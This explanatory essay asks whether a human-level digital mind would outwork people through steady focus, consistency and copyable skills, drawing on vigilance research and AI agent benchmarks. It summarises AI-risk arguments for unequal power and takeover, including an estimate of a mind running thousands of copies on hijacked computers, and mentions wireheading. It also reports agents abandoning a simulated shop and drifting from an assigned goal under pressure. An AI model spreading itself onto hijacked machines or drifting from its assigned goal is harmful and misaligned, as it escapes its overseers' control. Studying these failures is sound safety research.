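# Would a human-level artificial mind be more focused and consistent than people, and better at passing on skills?

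## The claim and what it assumes

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. It could be an artificial intelligence built from scratch or an upload, which is a program that copies the workings of a particular human brain. Since at least the early 2000s, writers on the risks of AI have argued that a digital mind would outperform people even if it were no more intelligent than they are. They argue that it would not tire, get bored or lose focus, and that it would decide the same case the same way each time. Once one copy had learned a skill, the others could have it at once, without years of schooling.

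Focus means keeping effort on the assigned goal for as long as the task lasts. Consistency means answering the same case equally well each time, and skill transfer means passing an ability from one mind to another. "Human-level" means about as capable as a median person on most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the same way, though AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, points to other readings of "human-level".

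The argument from focus, consistency and skill transfer does not assume that machines will become far more intelligent than any person. That is a separate, better-known claim that may also come true, and the two are easily confused.

### A claims handler and a machine of equal skill

Suppose an insurance company employs people to settle claims for damaged cars. A claims handler reads the file, checks the policy, perhaps phones the garage, and decides how much to pay. The company also has a machine that does the job exactly as well. If the machine and a rested handler were given the same file, an expert reviewer would, on average, find their decisions equally good.

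Today a company would build such a machine around a model, a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text and examples. The model's weights are the numbers in the network that hold what it learned. A large model has billions of them, stored in files like any other data. To settle an insurance claim, a computer loads the weights and gives the model a context, the text it works from, which includes the company's instructions, the policy and the garage's estimate. The model writes its answer about a word at a time, and each word is added to the context before the model writes the next.

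An instance is one running copy of the model. The company can run a thousand instances from the same weights, each with a different claim in its context. An agent is an instance that has tools, such as a search of the policy database or an email account, and takes many steps with them towards a goal. As it works, the record of its earlier steps fills a growing share of the context.

Work ordinarily changes the context but not the weights. An instance that worked out on Tuesday how a certain garage pads its estimates won't have that information on Wednesday unless someone saves a note for it or trains the weights again. A human handler's knowledge isn't divided this way between what she learned in training and what she picked up this week.

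### What equal skill leaves open

In its strongest form, the claim is that a machine no cleverer than a person would still achieve more over a year. It would do as well as a rested handler on any single file, but no better, so the difference over the year would have to come from something other than the quality of each attempt.

Steady focus matters most in long jobs. A difficult insurance claim may take forty separate steps, from reading the policy to checking a witness's dates. Suppose a worker gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and one uncaught mistake spoils the settlement. All forty steps will go right in about 67 percent of such claims. If tiredness lowers the rate per step to 98 percent, that figure falls to about 45 percent, so a worker who didn't tire would settle about 50 percent more claims correctly. These numbers are invented, and real handlers catch many of their own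 mistakes, but small lapses do compound over a long task.

Copying a skill from one machine to another saves training time. Suppose the insurer starts to cover electric cars, and a handler needs six weeks to learn how to assess a damaged battery. Training two hundred handlers takes 1,200 weeks of paid time, and every later recruit adds six more. If one machine learns the skill in the same six weeks, the other 199 instances need only a copy of its new weights.

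Consistency fits the strong form less neatly. Suppose the handler and the machine each settle 90 percent of files correctly, but the handler's errors depend on the day, while the machine's fall on the same files every time. Over a year they make the same number of mistakes. The company still gains from the machine's consistency, because two customers with the same dent get the same cheque, and a fault that recurs on one sort of file is easier to find and fix than an intermittent one. Until someone finds it, though, the fault affects every customer with that sort of file. Where the judgement is a matter of degree, such as a sum of money, a steadier worker can also be closer to the right answer, because random scatter around a sound average is itself an error. But then one might say that the two were never equally skilled per attempt.

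An artificial mind could have one of these advantages without the others. It may never tire and still give different answers when it reads the same file twice, and a distractible artificial mind is as easy to copy as an attentive one.

The word "transfer" is also ambiguous. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers often use it to mean applying a skill in a new domain, as when a handler who is good with cars turns out to be good with boats. Copying a machine doesn't produce this kind of transfer. If the first machine can assess batteries but is hopeless with boats, its copies will be the same.

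### Who has argued for which part

The argument that an artificial mind would be more focused began with motivation. People procrastinate, get bored, tire and burn out, and Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, held that a mind free of boredom and fatigue would have a clear advantage over them. He took from Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, two ways an upload could avoid these problems. Its operators could save a copy while it was rested and motivated, run the upload until it began to tire, then delete it and restart from the saved copy. Or they could edit the emulated brain to remove the neural effects of tiredness. An AI built from scratch might need neither, since its engineers might never give it boredom. Sotala also warned that a mind that alters its own motivation may become worse at pursuing its original goals, or may modify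 itself so that it only seems to achieve them, which the literature calls wireheading.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages of digital minds, five of hardware and five of software, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list. Most of the hardware advantages concern speed and size (neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs through about two billion cycles), which the equal-skill claim excludes. Fatigue comes under reliability, because brains tire after a few hours of work and decay after a few decades, while microprocessors do neither. The hardware therefore wouldn't force a mind running on it to tire, but this doesn't rule out that the mind might lose track of a long task even when the chip works perfectly.

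Later writers mostly assert the point. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, imagine a million copies of a cancer expert working around the clock, with "better concentration" and without the distractions of family, vacation and hobbies. They count this among the benefits of AGI but offer no evidence for it. They also think it extremely unlikely that language models will grow into AGI, so their claim is about a future mind of another design. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay that forecasts the automation of AI research, describes how a laboratory would teach one automated researcher, make replicas of it, and have them all work "with peak energy and focus day and night".

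The lists agree most on copying and sharing. Sotala noted that a new human worker takes two or three decades of upbringing, and that raising a child in the United States costs well over 200,000 dollars, while a new digital worker requires only the hardware to run it. "To the extent that skills can be modularized", he added, one mind could master a skill, pack it into a self-contained module and give it to all the others. At the extreme, a whole population might keep nearly all its skills in a small number of shared modules. Bostrom listed both duplicability and memory sharing, and described a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases, so that each knows what any of them learned in the past hour. He said this would require the minds to store what they know in a standard format, which he did not expect the first uploads to do.

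Genewein and colleagues list six advantages, including lossless replication, which copies an AI's memories as well as its code, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience. Similar instances could even pool the changes that training makes to their weights, an idea central to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI. In the same table, Genewein and colleagues caution that a recording of what somebody else saw and did can be insufficient for learning to make decisions oneself. They don't list focus or consistency, but they set out to include only properties that grow with more computing power, so the omission is not a denial.

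None of these lists includes consistency in the sense of judging like cases alike. Bostrom's "reliability" is about components. Sotala discusses human biases at length, but a bias is a systematic error, and a claims handler who always underpays young drivers is consistent. Voss and Jovanović come closest, but they name reliability and predictability among the requirements for AGI that make them doubt language models. The argument that machines would judge more consistently than people has therefore had to draw on the study of human judgement.

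### From equal skill to unequal power

Sotala connects greater productivity to the risk of catastrophe through what he calls optimization power, an agent's general ability to achieve its goals. He follows the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Optimization power depends on an agent's mental faculties, but also on its allies, its resources and its ability to get more of both. Two equally intelligent people can differ enormously in optimization power if one of them has a thousand colleagues who share her goals. Sotala's concern is that people will create digital minds whose goals are very different from humanity's and which, as a group, end up with more optimization power than humanity has. He calls anything that pushes in that direction an advantage. Tireless work and easy copying are advantages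 even without any rise in intelligence, so people who watched only for machines cleverer than themselves would miss them.

He also roughly estimated that a digital mind could run about 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked computers. The calculation appears to start from Folding@home, a project that borrows volunteers' computers, which at the time reached about 10^15 operations per second on 290,000 machines. It then seems to assume that the mind hijacks 350,000 computers, the size of the largest criminal network he cites, that each has a hundred times the power of a 2012 computer, and that each copy needs 10^13 operations per second. The last figure is close to a guess, since estimates in the same paper range from 10^11 to 10^25. Whether thousands of copies with one goal would work together is a separate question.

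There are also limits to what more workers and longer hours can achieve. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala considers the objection that extra intelligence helps little past a certain point, because the world is too unpredictable and the possibilities to weigh multiply too fast. For example, a handler who stays up all night will not predict next winter's storms any better. Sotala grants that the limits are real but argues that they don't imply humans are already close to them.

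The philosopher John Danaher, in a 2013 commentary on Sotala's survey for IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, gave the general idea a name, the Decisive Advantage Thesis. It holds that future AIs could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over humans. He wanted to know which other arguments lean on it, and found two. One is I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task is also better at designing machines, and so designs a better one, which does the same in turn. The other he calls the doomsday argument:

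1. If an entity is vastly more powerful than humans and its goals contradict or undermine theirs, doom for humans is likely to follow.
2. Any AI that exceeds human intelligence is likely to be vastly more powerful than humans.
3. Its goals are likely to contradict or undermine theirs.
4. So if there is such an AI, doom is likely to follow.

The thesis supports the premise about power. An unfriendly AI no more powerful than an unfriendly person would give people no new reason to worry.

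Danaher thought Sotala had made a reasonably powerful case for the thesis, but that the advantages were "not quite enough in themselves". Someone would still have to show that they are of the right kind to produce an explosion or a disaster. His reservation applies more strongly to the equal-skill claim than to the thesis he was discussing, because Good's argument needs a machine that is better than people at design, and a machine of equal skill could get there only through longer hours and more copies. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the expectation of rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions without enough support. If he is right, the explosion argument is seriously weakened, but the doomsday argument could survive, since it doesn't depend on how the machine becomes powerful. It does require the machine to be vastly more powerful than people, however,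 and being somewhat steadier than a claims handler would not make it so.

### An easily modified mind

Most of the advantages on Sotala's list assume, as he says himself, that digital minds are easy to understand and modify. Skill transfer, the removal of biases, the design of new mental modules, perfect co-operation, better communication and the use of extra parallel hardware all rely on this to some degree. To the extent that the assumption is false, these advantages shrink. He gives two reasons to doubt it. First, the behaviour of a whole mind may not be derivable from the behaviour of its parts. Second, intelligence may have no compact theory comparable to relativity in physics. It would then be more like a collection of separate tricks, and improving it would be slow.

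Copyability needs only enough hardware, which matters for neural networks because the insurer can copy all of the billions of weights without knowing which ones hold the knowledge of batteries. So the other 199 instances can have the skill without anyone understanding it, provided the company is willing to replace them with copies of the first. Adding the skill to a machine that has since learned other things, and has to keep them, is harder. Sotala's condition about modular skills and Bostrom's about standard formats apply in that case.

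Much the same division applies to focus. An engineer who wants to edit tiredness out of an emulated brain has to know what tiredness is in neural terms. A designer who hopes to leave boredom out of an AI has to control what goes into it, and with a network that learns from human writing, that control is plausibly weaker than Sotala supposed in 2012. Restarting from a rested copy requires no understanding of the mind, but it has a drawback he does not mention, which is that the restored copy lacks everything learned since the save. That hardly matters for a dented door, but in a fraud inquiry that runs for months, the operators would have to find some way to give the fresh copy what the tired one knew.

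## What tiredness, boredom and wandering attention cost people

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial on which a pointer moved in regular steps, and asked them to report the occasional double step. The longer they watched, the more double steps they missed. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the research since then, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that the decline in detection was robust after the first half hour, for sounds as well as sights. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15 minutes.

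The size of the decline depends on the measure. A watcher who misses more signals may have become worse at telling them from the background, or may want more evidence before reporting one. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from background, fell by an average of 0.71 in standardised units. But Klein and Feltmate describe a dispute over whether such losses are real. Watchers in these experiments raise few false alarms even at the start. If they grow more cautious, their correct reports drop while their false alarms have almost no room to fall, and the usual statistics can then wrongly indicate a loss of sensitivity. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found evidence for growing caution,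 lower sensitivity and lapses of attention.

Some of the caution may be sensible. Observers tend to expect too many signals at first, and Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported the idea that observers report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. A machine that never tired would have the same reason to report fewer.

People can also recover quickly. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, although urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* also found that feedback helped in an 18-minute task, where sensitivity fell by 1.09 standardised units without feedback and by 0.40 with it. Rats and jumping spiders show a similar decline, but Klein and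 Feltmate cite an experiment in which dolphins kept detecting target tones for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with half the brain at a time.

### The wandering mind

Mind-wandering is thinking about something other than the task at hand. Researchers measure it by interrupting people at intervals and asking what they were just thinking about. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (Zanesco and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that it happens in 30 to 50 percent of waking moments.

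That range overstates the loss to work, because people's minds also wander when they have nothing to do. *Long-term dynamics of mind wandering* followed 28 people through a twelve-hour day with up to 71 interruptions each. Their minds were wandering at about 36 percent of the interruptions, but they had a task at only half of those, or 17.5 percent of all interruptions. On these figures, their minds wandered for about 22 percent of the time they had a task.

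Zanesco and colleagues pooled almost half a million responses from more than 10,000 people in 68 research reports and found that minds wander more the longer a task goes on. It is harder to establish whether this causes the vigilance decrement, the decline in performance during a long task. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues, 2025), 310 students spent ten minutes on a task that required pressing a key for every digit except 3. An index of their accuracy fell by 6.9 percent during the task, while their ratings of how far their minds had strayed rose by 26 percent. The students whose ratings rose most also tended to lose the most accuracy (a correlation of −0.48), but something else, such as growing boredom, could cause both changes.

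A single lapse of attention has little effect on performance in laboratory tasks. In *Predicting task-general mind-wandering with EEG*, 18 people searched a display for a target and were right 95 percent of the time when their minds were wandering, against 97 percent when they were on task. *Detection of mind wandering using EEG* found no difference in accuracy, even though its 13 subjects reported mind-wandering 55 percent of the time. They were about 5 percent slower when their minds wandered, but that difference could be due to chance.

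People's minds wandered 34 percent of the time in the search task, so a worker who never drifted would raise overall accuracy only from about 96.3 to 97 percent. In a forty-step insurance claim, where one mistake spoils the settlement, that small gain would raise the share of faultless claims by a third, from about 22 to 30 percent. But picking out shapes on a screen is a poor stand-in for settling claims, and outside the laboratory the harm from a lapse varies enormously. Looking away from the road for two seconds usually has no consequences for a driver, but it occasionally causes a fatal crash.

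Incentives and training can also improve attention. Seli (2019) describes an experiment in which paying people for good performance reduced their mind-wandering. Amishi Jha, a psychologist who works with Zanesco, says in Medical Xpress (2024) that people report less mind-wandering after mindfulness training. Employers therefore have ways to reduce distraction without replacing staff with machines.

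### Endurance and attention

People who argue that a machine would outwork a person often confuse how long it can work with how well it concentrates. A rough calculation shows the difference in hours alone. Suppose a claims handler does six good hours of work a day, five days a week, for 47 weeks a year. That makes 1,410 hours. A machine that runs without a break works 8,760 hours a year, or 6.2 times as many.

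Suppose that lapses of attention reduce the handler's output during her good hours by 10 percent, a high estimate given the laboratory results above. A worker who had no lapses would produce 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much. Lapses would have to reduce her output by 84 percent before attention mattered as much as hours. The machine's advantages in hours and attention together multiply output by 6.9, and that factor would still be about 6.2 if the machine were as distractible as she is.

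The factor of 6.2 is also less impressive than it looks, because the insurer could get the same hours by hiring six people and part of a seventh. But it couldn't hire one person to work all those hours on a single job. A job that needs 1,410 hours of continuous thought by one mind takes the handler a year and the machine 59 days. Seven people working in turn would finish sooner than she would, but each would have to learn what the last one knew.

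The result is sensitive to the assumption of six good hours. If all eight hours of a working day were equally good, the factor would fall to 4.7. *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Blain and colleagues (2016) in which participants did either easy or hard memory and switching tasks for six hours. In the hard memory task, they had to compare each item with the one three places back. Accuracy held steady in both groups. But every half hour the participants also chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and the group with hard tasks grew steadily more impatient while the other group did not.

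If this holds for office work, counting errors by the hour would not capture all the effects of tiredness. A handler in her sixth hour might fill in forms as accurately as in her first but be quicker to close an awkward inquiry, which would be the kind of lost focus that matters in long jobs.

### Leaving fatigue out

Sotala listed several ways to avoid fatigue, including designing an AI without it and restarting an upload from a rested copy. An upload that works well for six hours could work well around the clock if it were restarted four times a day, but each restart would make it forget its work. Notes could preserve facts, but not what it had learned by practice.

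The operators could avoid some of this by letting one copy rest and sleep after it learned something, then saving a new snapshot and starting all later copies from that. The rest would then be needed once instead of every night. Long jobs that depend on what happened an hour ago would still suffer.

How easily a designer could leave fatigue out depends on what fatigue is. According to an influential but disputed theory, mental effort uses up some bodily resource, as running uses up the energy in muscles. If that were right, a computer with a steady power supply would have no such resource to run out of, and an upload would tire only because it reproduced the effects of a shortage that no longer existed. Agrawal and colleagues give reasons to doubt the theory. Multiple meta-analyses have challenged the experiments behind it, and nobody has identified the resource. Glucose is the usual candidate,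 but mental control doesn't seem to depend on glucose levels. Vision also makes some of the brain's largest demands on glucose, so if using glucose caused fatigue, recognising faces should be more tiring than multi-digit arithmetic, but people experience the opposite.

### The case for boredom

The main rival theory is also the main objection to the idea that a mind would be better off without boredom. In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the feeling of effort signals an opportunity cost. A person can do only a few demanding things at once, so concentrating on one task means giving up others, and the feeling grows as the alternatives become more attractive. According to a forum summary, *Kurzban et al. on opportunity cost models of mental fatigue*, a task should feel more boring if there is something more rewarding to do. On this view, building a mind without boredom and fatigue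 would remove a useful signal.

Agrawal and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation. They treat fatigue as a signal of the value of thinking things over, and boredom as a signal of the value of trying something else. Their model of fatigue concerns replay, in which the brain runs through past or possible experiences while the body rests. Researchers can see replay in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, where cells that mark places in a maze fire in sequence while the animal stands still.

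At each moment an agent in the model can act, which earns reward now, or replay a situation, which earns nothing now but may improve its later choices. The benefit of a replay is Gain × Need. Gain is how much better the agent expects to do in that situation if the replay changes its choice there. Need is how often it expects to be in that situation again, with later visits counting for less. Against this the agent has to set the cost of delay:

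Net value of replay = γ^τ × Gain × Need − (1 − γ^τ) × V

Here V is the total reward the agent expects if it starts acting at once, again with later rewards counting for less. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it arrives one action later. τ is the time one replay takes divided by the time one action takes. If the net value is positive, the agent should rest, and according to the theory, people feel this as fatigue.

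Suppose a claims handler is learning to assess batteries, with V at 100 points and γ at 0.9. Suppose also that going over a file in her head takes 4 percent of the time it takes to settle one, a ratio that Agrawal and colleagues estimate from rats. The delay then loses her about 0.42 points. If going over a puzzling file would gain her 0.5 points on each similar file, and she expects three more of them after discounting, the benefit is about 1.5 points and she should pause. Once she knows the work, going over the file might gain her only 0.1 points on each similar one. The benefit drops to 0.3 points, and she should carry on working. If going over a file took as long as settling one, the delay would lose her 10 points, and she should carry on in both cases.

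The paper's simulated agents, which had to find a reward in a grid of squares, went through the same sequence. At first they had nothing to replay, then they replayed a great deal, and they stopped once they knew the route. They replayed less in an easier grid, which fits Blain's finding that only the hard tasks changed people's choices.

For boredom, the agent adds a bonus to each option for what it might learn by choosing it. One standard formula for the bonus is √(2 ln n / nᵢ), where n is the number of choices so far and nᵢ is the number of times the agent has chosen that option. After 100 choices, 90 of them on dented doors and 10 on boats, the bonus is 0.32 for doors and 0.96 for boats. The agent will switch to boats unless doors pay at least 0.64 more, on a scale where the maximum reward is 1.

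The evidence for the theory is only suggestive. Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments by Helton and Russell in which people did better at a vigilance task after a rest than after working straight through. A different task in the middle helped more the less it resembled the first. Replay would explain these results, but so would the older idea that work depletes a mental resource, if different tasks draw on different supplies. It is also unclear what a person watching a dial for double steps still has to learn by replay, so boredom probably has to explain the vigilance decrement. The benefit of feedback fits that explanation, since *Effort and boredom shape our experience of time* describes boredom as a signal that an activity yields too little information or reward. More direct tests have given the theory less support. In some experiments, a more enjoyable alternative changed how effortful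 and boring people found the main task but did not affect their speed or accuracy, and offering more money for the alternative changed nothing.

### A rule for when to stop

If the theory is right, a mind with limited capacity must somehow compare what it is doing with what it could be doing. When an inquiry into a suspicious insurance claim has turned up nothing in three weeks, a claims handler gets bored and returns to her other files. A machine that lacked boredom and had nothing in its place might keep phoning the same garage. Its steady attention would then be a defect, and a serious one if the machine worked day and night.

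But the calculation doesn't require feelings. The agent needs estimates of a few quantities and a rule for stopping when one exceeds another. *Deciding How To Decide* (Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, 2015) describes the same dilemma in many kinds of self-control, where a mind has to weigh tying up shared resources for a while against the chance of a better outcome. A program can do that without disliking its work, but it can't manage with a crude rule, such as a limit of two hours per file. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* shows that the value of a pursuit depends on the time spent and the rewards obtained outside it. A good stopping rule therefore needs information about the rest of the queue, which a machine working on one file may not have. The insurer could supply that information or make the decision itself. The more independently a machine works, the more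 it has to make that decision on its own, and the more its stopping rule will have to do what boredom does in people.

Digital minds might also face a milder form of the trade-off. Agrawal and colleagues assume that replay and action exclude each other, since the hippocampus probably cannot represent an animal's actual position and an imagined one at the same time. An insurer with spare hardware could have one instance settle claims while a second reviewed yesterday's mistakes. Thinking would still take computing time, but it wouldn't have to interrupt the work.

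Boredom is not a very good guide to when people should stop a task, and theories about its purpose don't show that it serves that purpose well. *Propensity to intentional and unintentional mind-wandering* found that when people were interrupted during a simple reaction-time task, their minds had wandered on purpose 26 percent of the time and unintentionally 42 percent of the time. An unintended lapse could still be a sound decision made unconsciously, but it goes against what the person meant to do. In the study by Schwartzman and colleagues, more motivated students' minds wandered less as the task went on, but their accuracy fell at about the same rate as everyone else's. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still count the cause of the vigilance decrement, the decline in performance during sustained attention, among the central unsolved problems of their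 field.

A similar argument is that a mind that never wandered would be less creative. Godwin et al. (2023) note research suggesting that mind-wandering isn't always harmful, and Agrawal and colleagues speculate that it may be a way to explore in thought, though they leave this open. The experiments on lapses can't settle the question because they measure missed targets and slow responses, not any good ideas people had in the meantime. Comparing people before and after a break doesn't help much either, because rest improves performance by itself. A fair test would be to give everyone the same break and check whether the people whose minds wandered more came back with better ideas. If they did, designers would have a reason to copy mind-wandering, but they could let a machine wander between files, or set aside one instance to wander while the others worked on the claims.

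## Whether AI agents stay on task

AI agents often do worse late in a long job than early in it. By then the context has grown, and some of the accumulated text can mislead the model. The model itself hasn't changed. A claims agent on its thousandth step runs on the same weights as on its first, and it isn't worn out or bored.

An agent can also fail at a long job without losing focus, because a long job gives it more chances to make a mistake. From the outside, this kind of failure looks like a loss of focus.

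### How small errors add up

The earlier figures for a forty-step insurance claim come from a general formula. If an agent makes an error at each step with probability p, and one error spoils the job, it completes a job of n steps correctly with probability

success = (1 − p)^n

An agent that errs on 1 percent of steps completes 100 steps without error 37 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for an agent that errs on 0.1 percent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the formula to give the number of steps an agent can finish with a chosen probability s, which is ln s / ln(1 − p), where p is the error rate per step. The first agent has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and the second has an even chance of finishing 693. On a test of single steps, they would score almost the same, at 99 and 99.9 percent.

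The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If the agent catches and repairs nine in ten mistakes before they do any harm, a 1 percent error rate per step effectively becomes 0.1 percent, and a 100-step task succeeds 90 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. But if the same checks also spoil one correct step in 200, the success rate falls to about 55 percent.

An agent's attempts to repair its work help only if it can tell a mistake from a sound step. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they can check it against something external. For example, an AI agent handling insurance claims can check a payment against the policy limit, but it has no such test for whether a witness is telling the truth.

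The formula also assumes that p stays the same throughout a job. If so, the agent is as attentive at the end as at the start, however often it fails. To show that agents lose focus, researchers have to show that the error rate rises as the job goes on.

### What builds up in the context

Sinha and colleagues looked for such a rise with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to get 15 turns in a row right. Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, even though the researchers didn't count earlier mistakes against later turns.

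To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so a longer context does some harm by itself. This harm was almost absent in models with more than 200 billion weights. When they put mistakes into the record, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even in the largest models. They call this effect self-conditioning. Developers train a language model to continue a text in a probable way, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum may be a probable continuation.

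Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong record as after a correct one. Their developers gave them extra training that rewards success, and their software drops the reasoning of earlier turns from the context. Either could explain the difference, and deleting the earlier record also helped the other models. Sinha and colleagues contrast the other models' decline with the way people usually get better at a task with practice. The contrast is fair for people who are still learning a job, but the people who watched Mackworth's dial got worse.

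Irrelevant text can do more selective damage. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave 400 records, one at a time, to a small Qwen3 model that does not write out its reasoning. For each record, the model had to state how many it had processed, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and flag any code that had come up before. Without added text, it never lost count in 8,000 steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record, it lost count in all 20 runs, but any effect on its copying and adding was too small to detect. Unlike copying and adding, keeping count required the model to carry a value from each step to the next.

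In a follow-up, Serval changed the count in the model's own record to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number without correcting it. When each later record included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to that count in all 20 runs, usually at the next step. The reminder also protected the count against irrelevant text. Over 200 steps, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder, in none with it, and in 19 with neutral filler of the same length in its place. A single reminder after the first error worked only sometimes.

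The reminders came from a program that had the right answer. An insurer's software could easily count the files an agent has settled, but not track which of the agent's suspicions about a garage still stand. Some reminders also did harm. When Serval repeated the rules of the task before each record, the model made a mistake about repeated codes within 25 steps in all eight runs.

Mistakes about repeated codes also became more common late in undisturbed runs. The chance of a first such mistake rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1 percent afterwards. This rise resembles the vigilance decrement in people but seems to have a different cause, which is that the model had more to remember as a run went on. It missed recent codes no more often late in a run than early. It failed on codes it had last seen 150 or more steps before, and it began to mistake new codes for old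 ones, which happened once in the first half of the 20 runs and 39 times in the second. These results come from one small model and an artificial task, and Serval warns against extending the result about counting to harder arithmetic.

Long jobs also exceed the maximum length of a context. The harness, the software that runs the model's tools and manages its record, then has to summarise the record or drop the oldest parts. Chen and colleagues note that this allows a long task to be done with a short context, at some risk to correctness. Suppose an AI agent handling an insurance claim writes in its summary that a witness confirmed the date of a crash, and the harness discards the transcript of the phone call. If the witness confirmed only the month, the agent can no longer discover that from its own record. A human claims handler also forgets things, but she may remember a doubt she never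 wrote down.

### A year of running a shop

Laboratory tasks can isolate these causes, but they don't show how much the causes matter in a job. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each part of the work is very simple, yet the agents' performance often deteriorated over long periods. Vending-Bench 2 extends the job to a simulated year, and a further version has several agents compete, each running its own machine. *AutoVend* (2026), a similar test, notes that scoring agents by their final results reveals little about why they succeeded or failed.

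In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents and people run an online shop for 365 simulated days, and recorded what the agents did as well as what they earned. The shop started with 2,000 yuan in cash, a deposit of 1,000 yuan and room for 50 products. The catalogue held 98,843 real products from a Chinese wholesale site, with a year of real demand data for each. The shop kept no stock. When a customer ordered something, the shop paid a supplier immediately and received the customer's money later, unless the customer returned the item. Twice each simulated day, the operator could look for products, change prices, remove listings or do nothing.

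Eight models each ran the shop with two harnesses, the minimal ReAct and Hermes, which adds tools for planning, memory and writing code. Each of the 16 combinations ran the shop three times. Three people who had never run an online shop did it once each.

The people finished with 217,610 yuan on average. The best combination, Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, finished with 59,460 yuan, or 27.3 percent as much. To measure persistence, the researchers took each operator's least active 30 days and calculated the share of decision windows in which it used at least one of the shop's tools. That share was 100 percent for people and ranged from 10.6 to 99.4 percent for the model combinations.

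| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Windows with an action, least active 30 days | Tool calls in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three novices | 217.6 | 100% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.5 | 22.2% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.9 | 66.1% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.9 | 99.4% | 7,257 |
| Kimi K2.6, ReAct | 25.0 | 10.6% | 1,228 |
| Simple script | 24.5 | 100% | 3,236 |
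| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | 6.6 | 30.6% | 660 |

The script follows a few fixed rules. Every day it removes products that have sold nothing for a week or whose supplier has a problem, and it fills the gaps from a daily market report. It was as persistent as the people but finished with about a ninth of their assets, so persistence didn't guarantee good results. Six of the 16 model combinations did worse than the script. The most persistent model, GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct, acted in almost every window but finished well behind Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, which was idle in most of its windows during its quietest month. Across all the combinations, though, those that made more tool calls tended to finish with higher assets.

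Individual runs went wrong in different ways. Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover, and took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 windows, although it still had workable options. Its run resembled a person losing heart. Claude Opus 4.8 stuck too steadily to a bad policy. It acted on the assumption, false in the simulation, that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, and cut its range from 47 products to three. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the year as ending on day 285 and stopped filling empty places in the shop, although 83 days were left. It corrected itself only after day 285 had passed.

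The comparison included only three people and favoured them in some respects. They finished the simulated year in five calendar days, so they didn't have to stay interested in a shop for a whole year and could probably remember much of what they had done. The agents' harnesses had to compress long histories. With ReAct, once the record reached 160,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the model could save notes before the harness cut the record to the latest 30,000.

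A window without action isn't always a lapse, since someone running a real shop might sensibly check it only twice a week. A decline in activity is more worrying than a low level. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes acted in 62 percent of windows in one quarter but only 37 percent in a later one, and its winter gains in profit had faded by spring.

With the same eight models, final assets were 53 percent higher on average under the Hermes harness than under ReAct. Some of what looks like a model's ability to stay on task therefore comes from the software around it.

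### Keeping to the assigned goal

An agent can stay busy and still drift from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having agents manage an imaginary investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as low emissions from the companies in the fund. The agents then received news articles and emails promoting a rival goal, such as profit, but no order to change goals. The researchers scored drift by how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that an agent put into stocks suited to the original goal. A fall from 80 to 60 percent, for example, gave a drift score of 0.2.

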